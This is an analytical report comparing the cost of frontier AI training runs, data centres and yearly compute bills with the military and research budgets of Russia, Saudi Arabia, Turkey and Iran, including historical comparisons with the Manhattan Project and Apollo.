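Russia's budget is the largest of the four and the least transparent. The "classified residual" category made up about 79% of its national defence budget in 2025, up from 73% in 2024, and the government added another secret category for social costs. The visible part of the budget suggests strain. SIPRI describes a shift towards cheaper weapons bought in large numbers, especially drones, and higher prices from the suppliers that replaced those cut off by Western sanctions. A large AI programme would compete with the war in Ukraine for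 money, and probably for some electronics engineers.

A budget's yearly growth is a rough measure of how much a government can spend on something new. After inflation, Russia's military expenditure rose by 5.9% in 2025, or about $11 billion. Turkey's rose by about $2 billion and Saudi Arabia's by a little over $1 billion, while Iran's fell (dollar amounts are calculated). Russia's wartime increase was smaller than Anthropic's operating expenses of $12.65 billion, and Saudi Arabia's increase would have covered a single final training run.

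Research budgets are no easier to redirect. Hürriyet Daily News reports that 58.8% of Turkey's gross domestic spending on research and development (GERD) went on personnel, which leaves about $10 billion for buildings, machines and materials at all the country's laboratories (calculated). Companies carried out 65% of the research, and the government cannot simply order them to spend their research budgets on another organization's language model.

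Adding military expenditure to gross domestic expenditure on R&D (GERD) could count military research twice, because SIPRI includes it in military expenditure and GERD can include it too. In Saudi Arabia, organisations in public administration, defence and social security accounted for 32.9% of GERD, according to Okaz's *«الإحصاء»: السعودية ترفع الإنفاق على البحث والتطوير 17 %*, but it is unclear how much of that was military.

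### Market rates and purchasing power

Officials often report research spending at purchasing power parity, or PPP, a conversion rate that adjusts for local prices. A Russian engineer earns far less in dollars than an American one, so the same sum buys more research in Russia. Measured at PPP, Russia looks like a major research power. Its GERD is $72.4 billion, nearly three times the figure at market exchange rates, and the state's part of it is the fourth largest in the world, after those of the United States, China and Germany, according to Kommersant.

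The effect is even larger for Iran. *ایران در صدر بهرهوری پژوهشی میان ۲۰ قدرت علمی جهان*, from the state broadcaster's IRIB News, puts the country's research budget at $13.4 billion at PPP, about five times the figure at market exchange rates. The official who calculated it wanted to compare how many scientific papers countries publish per dollar, and PPP suits that comparison because most of the cost of a paper is salaries.

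For chips it is the wrong choice. Nvidia charges a buyer in Tehran (on the assumption of open sale) as many dollars as a buyer in Texas. Cheap local labour and construction can reduce only the domestic part of the bill:

cost of a site = imported part + local price level × domestic part

Dividing a country's GERD at market rates by its GERD at PPP gives a rough measure of local prices relative to the United States, about 0.35 for Russia and 0.19 for Iran. A one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion in the United States, of which servers and networks account for about $24 billion. If everything else were available locally at local prices, the site would cost about $29 billion in Russia and $27 billion in Iran. The real saving would be smaller than this quarter or so, because much of the remaining $14 billion goes on transformers, generators and cooling equipment that these countries would at least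 partly import. Stating either state's budget at PPP raises it by far more than this saving justifies.

### Paying in hard currency

Chip suppliers want hard currency (widely accepted, fairly stable money such as dollars or euros), but these governments collect taxes in roubles, riyals, lira and rials. To buy $24 billion of servers, a government would have to obtain that much hard currency from exports, reserves or foreign lenders, even if there were no export controls.

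Saudi Arabia has the least difficulty paying for a data centre in dollars. It sells oil for dollars and fixes the riyal at 3.75 to the dollar, so the cost in riyals is predictable. Russia and Iran also earn foreign currency from oil, though sanctions make the proceeds harder to collect and spend. Brent crude was trading near $113 a barrel on 30 October 2026, the day of Karahan's report. That price helps all three exporters as long as they can ship their oil. Turkey imports most of its energy, so high oil prices leave it fewer dollars to spend on a data centre.

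The fall of the lira also makes a data centre priced in dollars more expensive for Turkey. By that day a dollar cost 49.9 lira, compared with the 39.5 behind the minister's figure for 2025. At those rates, the price of a $38 billion data centre would have risen from about 1.5 trillion lira to 1.9 trillion. The increase of roughly 400 billion lira is more than the 308.6 billion set aside for research in Turkey's 2026 central budget. Tax receipts also rise with inflation, so the real burden grows more slowly than the price in lira. But a ministry with a fixed lira budget and a dollar contract would run short within months.

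Inflation in Iran averaged 42% in 2025, and military spending rose in rials but fell in real terms. Iran also has several exchange rates, so any dollar figure for its budget depends partly on the rate used to convert it.

### Money outside the budget

Iran funds parts of its drone and missile programmes directly from oil revenues that do not appear in its official military budget. SIPRI thinks the budgeted sums for arms makers are probably only a small part of what Iran spends on procurement, but nobody outside the government knows how large the hidden part is. Even if Iran's true military expenditure were three times the official figure, or about $22 billion, a one-gigawatt data centre would cost 171% of it (own calculation). A $1 billion final training run would cost 4.5% of it, which is close to Turkey's share. The uncertainty therefore matters a good deal to whether Iran could pay for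 one model, but very little to whether it could own a large data centre.

Of the four governments' military budgets, Saudi Arabia's is the poorest guide to ability to pay, because the state also has the Public Investment Fund. This sovereign wealth fund, which invests on behalf of the state, held assets of more than $900 billion at the end of 2024, so a $38 billion data centre would amount to about 4% of its holdings. None of the other three states has a comparable fund. Most of the wealth is in company shares, property and unfinished construction projects within the kingdom, which the fund cannot sell quickly or at full price. But it can borrow against its assets, and it can take a stake in a data centre in the hope of a profit, which a defence ministry normally cannot.

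Russia has large reserves that it cannot use, because Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's assets after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Even if Russia could buy chips freely, that money would stay frozen, and the interest on it already goes towards repaying loans made to Ukraine. The Group of Seven rich democracies lent Ukraine $37.9 billion under this arrangement in 2025, almost exactly the price of a one-gigawatt data centre.

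Even reserves that are not frozen may be unavailable to spend. Saudi Arabia needs a large stock of dollars to defend its fixed exchange rate. Turkey's central bank owes part of its gross reserves to commercial banks that have deposited or swapped foreign currency with it. A government that spent such reserves on chips would risk a run on its currency, which would make further chip purchases more expensive.

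### The comparison

Subject to those cautions, the table compares five costs with each state's military expenditure in 2025. The $1 billion cost of a final run is a round number within the range supported by the evidence on 2025 and 2026 models. The $40 billion compute bill is Anthropic's, based on its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026. All percentages are calculated from these figures.

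| Cost | Russia ($190bn) | Saudi Arabia ($83.2bn) | Turkey ($30.0bn) | Iran ($7.4bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run, $1bn | 0.5% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 14% |
| One year of owning and running a 1 GW site, $8.5bn | 4.5% | 10% | 28% | 115% |
| Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025, $12.65bn | 7% | 15% | 42% | 171% |
| Building and equipping a 1 GW data centre, $38bn | 20% | 46% | 127% | 514% |
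| A frontier developer's yearly compute bill, $40bn | 21% | 48% | 133% | 541% |

Against GERD, the same costs look much heavier, particularly for Russia and Saudi Arabia.

| Cost | Russia (about $25bn) | Saudi Arabia ($9.2bn) | Turkey ($24.8bn) | Iran (about $2.6bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run, $1bn | 4% | 11% | 4% | 38% |
| One year of owning and running a 1 GW site, $8.5bn | 34% | 92% | 34% | 327% |
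| Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025, $12.65bn | 51% | 138% | 51% | 487% |
| Building and equipping a 1 GW data centre, $38bn | 152% | 413% | 153% | 1,460% |
| A frontier developer's yearly compute bill, $40bn | 160% | 435% | 161% | 1,540% |

Russia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey could each afford a single final run on either measure. A $3 billion run, near the top of the plausible range for a 2026 flagship, would equal 1.6% of Russia's military expenditure, 3.6% of Saudi Arabia's, 10% of Turkey's and 41% of Iran's, though counting hidden oil money could lower Iran's share considerably.

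Anthropic's expenses in 2025 equalled about half of what firms, universities and ministries together spent on research that year in Russia, and about half in Turkey. They equalled 79% of government-funded research in Russia, 164% in Turkey and 291% in Saudi Arabia. None of these governments could run such a programme from its existing science budget without closing most of its other research, so the money would have to come from defence, oil or borrowing.

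The data centre row compares a purchase that lasts for years with a single year's budget. If a state spread the $38 billion evenly over three years of construction, it would pay about $12.7 billion a year, about the same as Anthropic's 2025 expenses. Turkey would have to give up 42% of its military expenditure for three years, which is still hard to imagine. Saudi Arabia would give up 15%, about as much as a large arms programme might take. In practice, the payments would be concentrated towards the end, when the chips arrive.

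The $40 billion row overstates what a state without customers would have to spend. Leaving out Anthropic's customer-related costs lowers the figure to roughly $23 billion a year, which works out to 12% of Russia's military expenditure, 28% of Saudi Arabia's, 77% of Turkey's and about three times Iran's. Keeping up with OpenAI, however, could cost more than $40 billion.

The years do not quite match either, because the budgets are for 2025 and the largest costs are for 2026. SIPRI normally publishes each year's figures the following April. The difference is unlikely to matter much for Russia, because its military expenditure would have to grow by a quarter in one year to reduce the percentage in the last row from 21% to 17%. For Turkey and Iran, a fall in the currency could easily raise the percentages.

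The $40 billion bill looks smaller when compared with total government spending. It equals about 4% of Russian government spending, 10% of Turkey's central budget and 12% of Saudi Arabia's, but slightly more than Iran's entire public budget (arithmetic). Russia could in principle find the money by cutting elsewhere, and Saudi Arabia could turn to its investment fund. For Turkey, the bill is about six times what the central budget spends on all research.

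## The view that a mid-sized state can afford a frontier run

The argument that money is not the obstacle starts with the final training run, the cheapest item in that comparison. At about $1 billion, it would take 0.5% of Russia's yearly military expenditure and 3.3% of Turkey's. A company has to earn that sum back, or persuade investors that it will, but a government can fund a model as it funds a submarine, without expecting it to make money. Governments have also paid far more than $1 billion for projects they thought vital. On this view, a state without a frontier model has chosen to spend its money on something else.

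Published versions of the argument tend to concern either a much richer state or a much smaller model. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate that if the United States spent the same share of its economy on AI as it once spent on the atomic bomb or the space race, it could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 400 times the training compute of Grok 4 (arithmetic). *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that a "usable" model in Brazil or Mexico would cost $8 million to $14 million to train on H100s. Such a model would serve government needs without matching the leading models, at about a hundredth of the price of a $1 billion run. Neither study shows that Turkey could pay for a frontier model, so the case for that depends on its premises.

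### A project that need not make money

A state that does not seek a profit has lower costs to cover. The yearly cost of $8.5 billion for a one-gigawatt site includes the return that investors and lenders expect. On $24 billion of servers and networks with a five-year life, an 8% return works out to about $1.2 billion a year on top of the cost of the equipment itself. A state paying out of oil revenue could ignore that charge, although it would give up whatever else the money might have earned.

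A state with nothing to sell would save money by not needing a profit, but it would lose much more by having no revenue from customers. Based on Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026, it would have to provide roughly $23 billion a year itself.

The model's purpose also matters. The US Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compares the first two programmes with the energy research that followed the 1973 oil embargo. The government was the only customer for the bomb and the moon landing, and each had a single clear goal. Energy research had several conflicting goals and needed private buyers. It cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years, more than either of the others, and most observers think it achieved less. A model built for intelligence agencies would resemble the bomb, with the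 government as its only customer. One meant to modernise a whole economy would be more like the energy research, because it would need local firms to use it, and they might prefer a better foreign model.

Mid-sized states might not always have the choice of using foreign models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the United States ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. This gives governments a good reason to call a model of their own vital.

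### The bomb and the moon landing

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The Congressional Research Service puts the cost of Apollo at $98 billion in 2008 dollars over 14 years. The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* puts it at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to the first landing. Inflation since 2008 explains only part of the gap, so the two estimates probably use different price indexes or cover different programmes.

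For a smaller economy, a project's share of national income is a better guide than its total cost. In their most expensive years, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took 0.4% of American GDP, and they took 1% and 2.2% of federal spending respectively. Berg and Ho use 0.8% of GDP for the space race because they count all of NASA's budget. The table multiplies the four states' 2025 figures by two of these shares and gives the results in billions of dollars.

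| Yearly effort | Russia | Saudi Arabia | Turkey | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% of GDP, as for either project at its peak | 10 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| 2.2% of government spending, as for Apollo at its peak | 21 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 0.8 |

The first row supports this view. All four states, even Iran, could pay for a $1 billion run in a year without a greater effort than the United States made. The $8.5 billion for owning and running a one-gigawatt site is harder to cover. Russia could do so on either measure, Turkey only on the second, and Saudi Arabia and Iran on neither.

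Berg and Ho's method estimates how much computing this money would buy. It assumes three years of steady investment, with 80% spent on hardware, and chips that do 30% more work per dollar each year. The project then uses all this hardware for a single 100-day run. At $244 billion a year, the result is 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. The result is proportional to spending, so Russia's $10 billion a year would buy about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the computing used to train Grok 4, and Iran's $1.4 billion would buy slightly more than Grok 4 used. Within three years, any of the four states could in principle train a model larger than the largest known run of 2025, which is probably the best evidence for the view that money is not the obstacle.

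But 0.4% of GDP is about $122 billion a year for the United States and $10 billion for Russia, and chip makers charge both in dollars. If Russia spent the same share of GDP as the United States, it would have a twelfth of the American budget. The United States could also take over the computers its companies already own, which Berg and Ho think would by itself allow larger runs about a year sooner. None of the four states has a comparable stock of chips to take over. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the leading run three years after Grok 4 would be more than ten times the size of Russia's (arithmetic).

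The American projects had fixed targets. The Manhattan Project had achieved its purpose when Japan surrendered, and Apollo met its main goal in July 1969. The Congressional Research Service notes that funding for both rose and then fell quickly. A frontier model leads for only a few months before a rival releases a better one, so a state that wanted to stay at the frontier would have to keep spending at or above the peak rate.

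The atomic bomb project also far exceeded its original budget. Its planners first expected to spend about $148 million between 1942 and 1944, but the final cost was about fifteen times that. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding for the project, knowing almost nothing about it. A government that budgets for one successful training run, with no allowance for failed experiments, could underestimate its costs just as badly.

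### Pakistan's nuclear weapons

Pakistan is a closer match for Iran than the wartime United States is. Its GDP is about $410 billion, calculated from SIPRI's figures, compared with about $350 billion for Iran. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which lobbies for disarmament, estimates that Pakistan spent $1.5 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025, according to Arab News' *Pakistan nuclear weapons spending rose 18% in 2025, faster than India*. That is 0.37% of GDP, close to the American peak, and about 13% of Pakistan's military expenditure, which SIPRI puts at $11.9 billion.

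The estimate is rough because Pakistan does not publish what it spends on nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) cites a figure of $2.2 billion for 2011, of which $1.8 billion was the core cost. Other estimates it collected for about the same period range from $800 million to $2.5 billion a year. Even the lowest would nearly pay for a $1 billion training run every year.

Pakistan's nuclear programme is a partial answer to the objection about end points, because Pakistan has to maintain its arsenal and is still expanding it. A fairly poor state can sustain an open-ended technical programme for years if it fears a neighbour enough. But nuclear weapons stay useful when other countries build better ones. A Pakistani warhead can deter India even if American warheads are far more advanced. An older AI model may also be good enough for many government tasks, but it would not be frontier-competitive,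 and the claim at issue is that a mid-sized state can afford a model that is.

### Saudi Arabia's data centres

Saudi Arabia's most relevant megaproject is the data-centre construction planned for HUMAIN, the kingdom's state-backed AI company. Woodward and Rogoyski put the investment at more than $100 billion, towards 2,200 megawatts of capacity. That is about $45 billion a gigawatt, in line with the capital costs of American sites. The total is about 8% of one year's Saudi GDP and more than the kingdom's entire military spending in 2025, though it would be spread over several years. The Saudi government is evidently willing to consider spending on this scale.

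HUMAIN may not carry out these plans, however, and Woodward and Rogoyski list execution as one of its risks. The neighbouring United Arab Emirates has gone further, reportedly investing about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It has produced the Falcon family of open-weight models, but it still depends on American chips and has accepted American conditions on their use. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the United States and China is credibly on the way to independent frontier capability. Some of the Emirates' dependence would disappear if chips were on open sale, but money on this scale has already been available in the Gulf and has not so far produced a frontier developer.

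### How much a determined state can reallocate

Russia is the best recent example of a government finding large sums for something it considers vital. According to SIPRI, its military spending rose by 96% in real terms between 2016 and 2025. That works out to about $93 billion more a year at 2025 prices, over twice the $40 billion that a frontier developer spends on compute. Part of the increase came from economic growth, but the military's share of GDP also rose, from 5.4% to 7.5%, which alone accounts for about $53 billion a year.

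States can also increase their spending quickly. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 29/2025* (2025), from the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, cites an earlier SIPRI estimate that Russian military spending rose by 38% in 2024, to $149 billion. That implies an increase of about $41 billion, slightly more than the price of a one-gigawatt data centre. SIPRI has since revised its series, so the exact amount is uncertain.

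Russia raised its spending while fighting the largest war in Europe since 1945. Civilian social spending, as SIPRI classifies it, has fallen steadily since 2022. Much of the new money went on soldiers and domestically made weapons, which the state can pay for in roubles. To spend the same money on Nvidia hardware, it would have had to obtain dollars first. The rise in spending is good evidence that an authoritarian government can overcome domestic resistance, but weaker evidence that it could buy imported hardware on the same scale.

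The other three states have not made a comparable shift. Turkey's military expenditure rose by 94%, almost as fast as Russia's, but its share of GDP slipped from 2.0% to 1.9%, so economic growth paid for the increase. Saudi spending rose by 12% and Iranian spending fell by 0.9%, and both countries now spend a smaller share of GDP on their militaries than in 2016. The Saudi share fell from 9.2% to 6.5%. Returning to the 2016 share would raise about $35 billion a year for Saudi Arabia, while Iran would raise only about $2.5 billion by doing the same (arithmetic). Of the four, Saudi Arabia probably has the most room for a new project without a war to justify it.

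A government that can afford a frontier run may still have better uses for the money. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that states starting with little AI capability would get far more security from running existing models on computers they control, which would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Belfield's table of costs

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers affordability over a longer period. One of the four institutions he explores is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would build frontier models together. He weighs its advantages, including shared costs, against its drawbacks without reaching a conclusion, and estimates those costs for seven generations of models. He names the generations after OpenAI's GPT series, but they are steps in scale, so products later sold under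 those names may not match them. Costs are in 2023 dollars, and a cluster means the chips and data centre used for the run.

| Generation | Training run | Size of run (FLOP) | Year of run | Cluster | Cluster size (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | $10,000–100,000 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 2019 | $100,000–1 million | Hundreds |
| GPT-3 | $1–10 million | 3 × 10^23 | 2020 | $10–100 million | 1,000 |
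| GPT-4 | $10–100 million | 2 × 10^25 | 2022 | $100 million–1 billion | 10,000 |
| GPT-5 | $100 million–1 billion | 10^26–10^27 | 2025? | $1–10 billion | 100,000 |
| GPT-6 | $1–10 billion | 10^27–10^28 | 2028? | $10–100 billion | 1 million |
| GPT-7 | $10–100 billion | 2 × 10^29 | 2030? | $100 billion–1 trillion | 10–30 million |
| GPT-8 | $100 billion–1 trillion | 9 × 10^29 | After 2030 | Over $1 trillion | 100 million |

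Belfield took the first three run costs from Epoch AI's database: $50,000, $2.1 million and $41 million. He placed each cluster one bracket above its run, because a cluster typically costs about ten times as much. For the later generations, he extended past trends and drew on press reports of a planned $100 billion data centre. He found the results consistent with a forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that runs would cost about $1 billion in 2024 and perhaps $10 billion a generation later.

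The table has no entry dated 2026, but the generations on either side can be checked. Grok 4, which cost about $490 million in 2025 and used about 100,000 H100-equivalents, fits the GPT-5 row well. Woodward and Rogoyski put a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion in 2026, also within Belfield's range. Colossus 2, at nearly a gigawatt, is a cluster of the GPT-6 class well before his date for the run. It is less clear whether any developer has yet spent more than $1 billion on a single run. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion for the leading models of late 2027. Each of Belfield's brackets spans a factor of ten, so agreement with them is a weak test of his estimates.

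His tenfold gap between run and cluster looks too small for a state that builds a site for one model, because a three-month run on a one-gigawatt site costs about an eighteenth of the site's purchase price. The table also leaves out staff and experiments. If final training runs use a tenth of R&D compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, a $1 billion run implies about $10 billion of R&D compute in total, or a third of Turkey's military expenditure (own calculation).

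Belfield links certain costs to certain actors, though he does not say who drops out at each generation. By 2024, costs had excluded universities, open-source groups and start-ups without a large partner. That left Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, the AI companies allied with them and their Chinese equivalents. He thought that spending hundreds of billions on a cluster and a run would mean "betting the company" even for the largest firms, and that a trillion-dollar cluster would probably need a government.

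Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest an average of $181 billion each in 2026, though not all of it in frontier AI. That average is close to Russia's entire military expenditure. A GPT-7 cluster would cost at least $100 billion, more than Saudi Arabia spends on its military in a year. Belfield thinks even the United States might benefit from sharing costs of that size with allies.

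## The view that rising costs outrun state budgets

Belfield's table gives one price for each generation of models. A state that wanted to keep up with the leaders would have to pay for each new generation. On this view, the state's budget should be compared with the cost of a programme that it renews every year at a higher price, rather than with the cost of a single run.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used in a frontier training run has grown fivefold a year since 2020, but the computing that a dollar buys has grown by only 49% a year since 2023. At these rates, if Turkey matched the largest run in one year and then spent the same sum every year, better chips would let it do about 1.5 times as much computing in the second year, but the largest run would be five times as large. Turkey's run would then be about 30% of the size of the largest, and 9% in the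 third year. To keep matching the largest run, Turkey would have to multiply its spending by about 3.4 every year.

Construction time makes this worse, because the leaders keep expanding while a newcomer builds. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Hyperion site should have the computing capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, compared with 1.5 million at Colossus 2, the largest known site today.

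### What the growth rates measure

Forecasts of AI spending draw on several growth rates, some of which count dollars and some computing power.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Counted in |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4× | Dollars |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3× | Dollars |
| Cost of one frontier training run | 2.4× or 3.5× | Dollars |
| Size of one frontier training run | 5× | FLOP |
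| AI chips sold worldwide each quarter | 2.5× | Computing power |
| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies | 1.7× | Dollars |

The first two rates come from a November 2026 estimate by Epoch AI. They are the closest to what a state would have to budget for, because they cover everything the two companies pay for computing in a year. Anthropic's annualised bill rose 92-fold between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, or just over fourfold a year.

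Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of a single run grew 2.4 times a year, while Epoch AI's current estimate is 3.5 times. Most of the difference probably comes from the starting year, since Woodward and Rogoyski cite the lower rate for the period since 2016 and the higher one for the period since 2020. An older Epoch AI page lists costs, in 2023 prices, of about $2 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and about $500 million for Grok 4 in 2025, which imply growth of 2.9 times a year. The current rate of 3.5 is also close to the 3.4 that Turkey would need to keep its place.

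The growth rate for chip sales is lower. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Dividing by the same 49% gain gives growth in spending of about 1.7 times a year. Capital spending by the giant cloud companies has been rising at the same rate, 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore been increasing their spending about twice as fast as the industry that supplies them, which they can do only as long as they can take share from other buyers.

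### The bill in 2027

The table shows the rate at which Anthropic would be spending in the third quarter of 2027, calculated by multiplying its current bill by each of three yearly growth rates. The lowest, 2.4, comes from the older work on single runs and serves as a cautious case, while 3 is OpenAI's recent rate and 4 is Anthropic's. The lower rows cover research alone and assume that it still takes about two thirds of Anthropic's compute, as it did in the first half of 2026. The percentages are shares of each state's military expenditure in 2025.

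| Yearly bill | Russia | Saudi Arabia | Turkey | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute, today: $40bn | 21% | 48% | 133% | 541% |
| Growing 2.4×: $96bn | 51% | 115% | 320% | 1,300% |
| Growing 3×: $120bn | 63% | 144% | 400% | 1,620% |
| Growing 4×: $160bn | 84% | 192% | 533% | 2,160% |
| Research only, today: $27bn | 14% | 32% | 89% | 360% |
| Growing 2.4×: $64bn | 34% | 77% | 213% | 865% |
| Growing 4×: $107bn | 56% | 128% | 356% | 1,440% |

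Even in the cautious case, the full bill is more than Saudi Arabia spends on its military. Budgets also grow, but far more slowly. If Russia's military expenditure rose by 5.9% in both 2026 and 2027, as it did in 2025, the $160 billion bill would still equal 75% of the 2027 total.

Anthropic's contracts give some idea of which row is most likely. Payments of $69.8 billion are due in the twelve months after September 2026, about 1.7 times the current bill. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year, or 2.6 times the current bill, once suppliers have delivered all the capacity, though some of it arrives after 2027. Short-term capacity, which made up about half of the compute bill in the third quarter, would add to these amounts. Anthropic could therefore reach $96 billion with little capacity beyond what it has already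 contracted for, but reaching $160 billion would require substantial new purchases.

OpenAI's plans imply a similar amount. Epoch AI reports an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, the cost would be about $100 billion a year, at $8.5 billion per gigawatt.

A lower growth rate buys a state less time than one might expect. The time until the bill reaches a given budget is:

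years = ln(budget ÷ current bill) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

A bill of $40 billion would pass Russia's entire military expenditure of $190 billion in about 13 months if it grew fourfold a year, and only about eight months later if it grew 2.4-fold. These are extrapolations, and neither rate can last for long. But slower trends would also reach a similar level by the end of the decade. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covers more than 500 machines, projects from past growth that the largest one in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts of power and contain $200 billion of hardware (*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025)).

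### Customers pay for the growth

Anthropic can keep increasing its spending because its revenue is rising too. In the first half of 2025, its operating expenses were about $3.3 billion and its operating loss was $2.1 billion. A year later, its expenses were five times as high, but its loss had fallen by two thirds. A state running the same programme without customers would have had to fund most of that increase itself.

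Anthropic earned $0.40 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, describe a loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better models. They put the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at a yearly rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. A finance ministry has no such loop, because a better model would raise tax receipts only if it made the whole economy grow faster, and that would take years to show up in a budget.

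The state could drop the computing that serves customers, as the lower rows of the table assume, but this would reduce the bill without slowing its growth. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the cost of serving Anthropic's customers rose 2.3 times. A state would still have to pay for research, and Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose nearly fivefold over the same period, from about $1.2 billion (arithmetic).

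### Woodward and Rogoyski's argument

In August 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski concluded that training at the leaders' pace is unrealistic for nearly every state and "out of reach" for a state that starts with little or no capability. They estimate that costs at the leading edge grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and they expect the gap between producers of frontier models and everyone else to widen.

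Woodward and Rogoyski consider two trends that might help a latecomer. A fixed level of capability gets cheaper quickly, so a determined state can always build last year's model, but by then the leaders have moved on. Growth in frontier computing may also be slowing as power, capital and data run short. They think the state would still have to reinvest larger sums each year after a slowdown, and they add that forecasts of a plateau in AI have repeatedly come too early.

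The best evidence for this view is what richer governments have chosen to build. Britain has committed £2 billion to expanding its public computing twentyfold by 2030. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The European Union hopes to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. That is about a fifth of the 550,000 or so already in Colossus 2, which a single company runs. Turkey and Iran seem unlikely to do better than the EU. However, neither Britain nor the EU has tried to match the leaders at any price, so their plans reflect what they think is worth buying, which may be less than they could afford.

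The article's cost figures are weaker. Woodward and Rogoyski forecast that a leading model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion in late 2027. They base this forecast mainly on a web page by a firm called Deluair Consultancy, and the only other source they cite for it is the study by Cottier and colleagues, whose data end in 2023. They also rely on the consultancy's page for much of what they say about the price of a large cluster and the possible slowdown. They published the article as a draft without peer review, and they warn that its cost estimates are very uncertain.

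The forecast may well be too low. If the cost of a run grows from Grok 4's $490 million in July 2025, it will reach nearly $4 billion by November 2027 at 2.4 times a year, or about $9 billion at 3.5 times a year. Even $9 billion would be only 5% of Russia's military expenditure and 11% of Saudi Arabia's, though it would be 30% of Turkey's and more than all of Iran's. The cost of a single run therefore does not show that the frontier is out of reach for Russia or Saudi Arabia. That conclusion depends on the cost of the yearly programme and on the shortages of power and researchers that Woodward and Rogoyski also describe.

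### What could slow the growth

Investors could become less willing to pay. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, which would make them more dependent on borrowing. In October, shares of CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI computing, fell by more than 30% amid worries about debt, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*. It also reports that two customers accounted for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. About 80% of Anthropic's sales depended on how much customers used its models, so revenue could fall quickly while its payments to suppliers stayed fixed.

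You and Bye also caution that the jump in revenue in 2026 may come from a single advance, AI agents that could handle real programming work, and that growth could slow once most of the likely customers have adopted them. OpenAI's growth slowed in a similar way after the launch of ChatGPT.

So far, Anthropic has had little trouble borrowing. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Most of the lenders had some protection from Broadcom or Google. One group of investors lent $4.5 billion without that protection at 8.5% interest, while the largest protected group accepted 5.75%. Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, want to use the same arrangement to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028. Lenders made most of these loans before share prices fell in October, but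 Broadcom's further $63 billion deal and Anthropic's successful listing in November came after the fall had begun.

If funding ran out, Anthropic would still owe most of what it has contracted to pay. The projection for 2027 would then fall to around $70 billion, which is 37% of Russia's military expenditure, 84% of Saudi Arabia's and more than twice Turkey's (own calculation). Chips would probably also become cheaper to rent, which could benefit a government with cash, but one that needed to borrow would face the same nervous lenders.

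Chip supply sets a firmer limit, but probably a later one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their capacity every year while world capacity tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip industry. Continued fourfold growth would then require the world to more than double its AI investment every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

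If Anthropic's spending immediately had to match the industry's growth rate of 1.7 times a year, its bill would be about $68 billion in late 2027, close to the figure for a financing squeeze. But there is little sign of this happening so soon. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the Google-designed chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. A chip shortage would slow the leaders, but it would also hurt a state entering the field, which would have to outbid them for the same chips.

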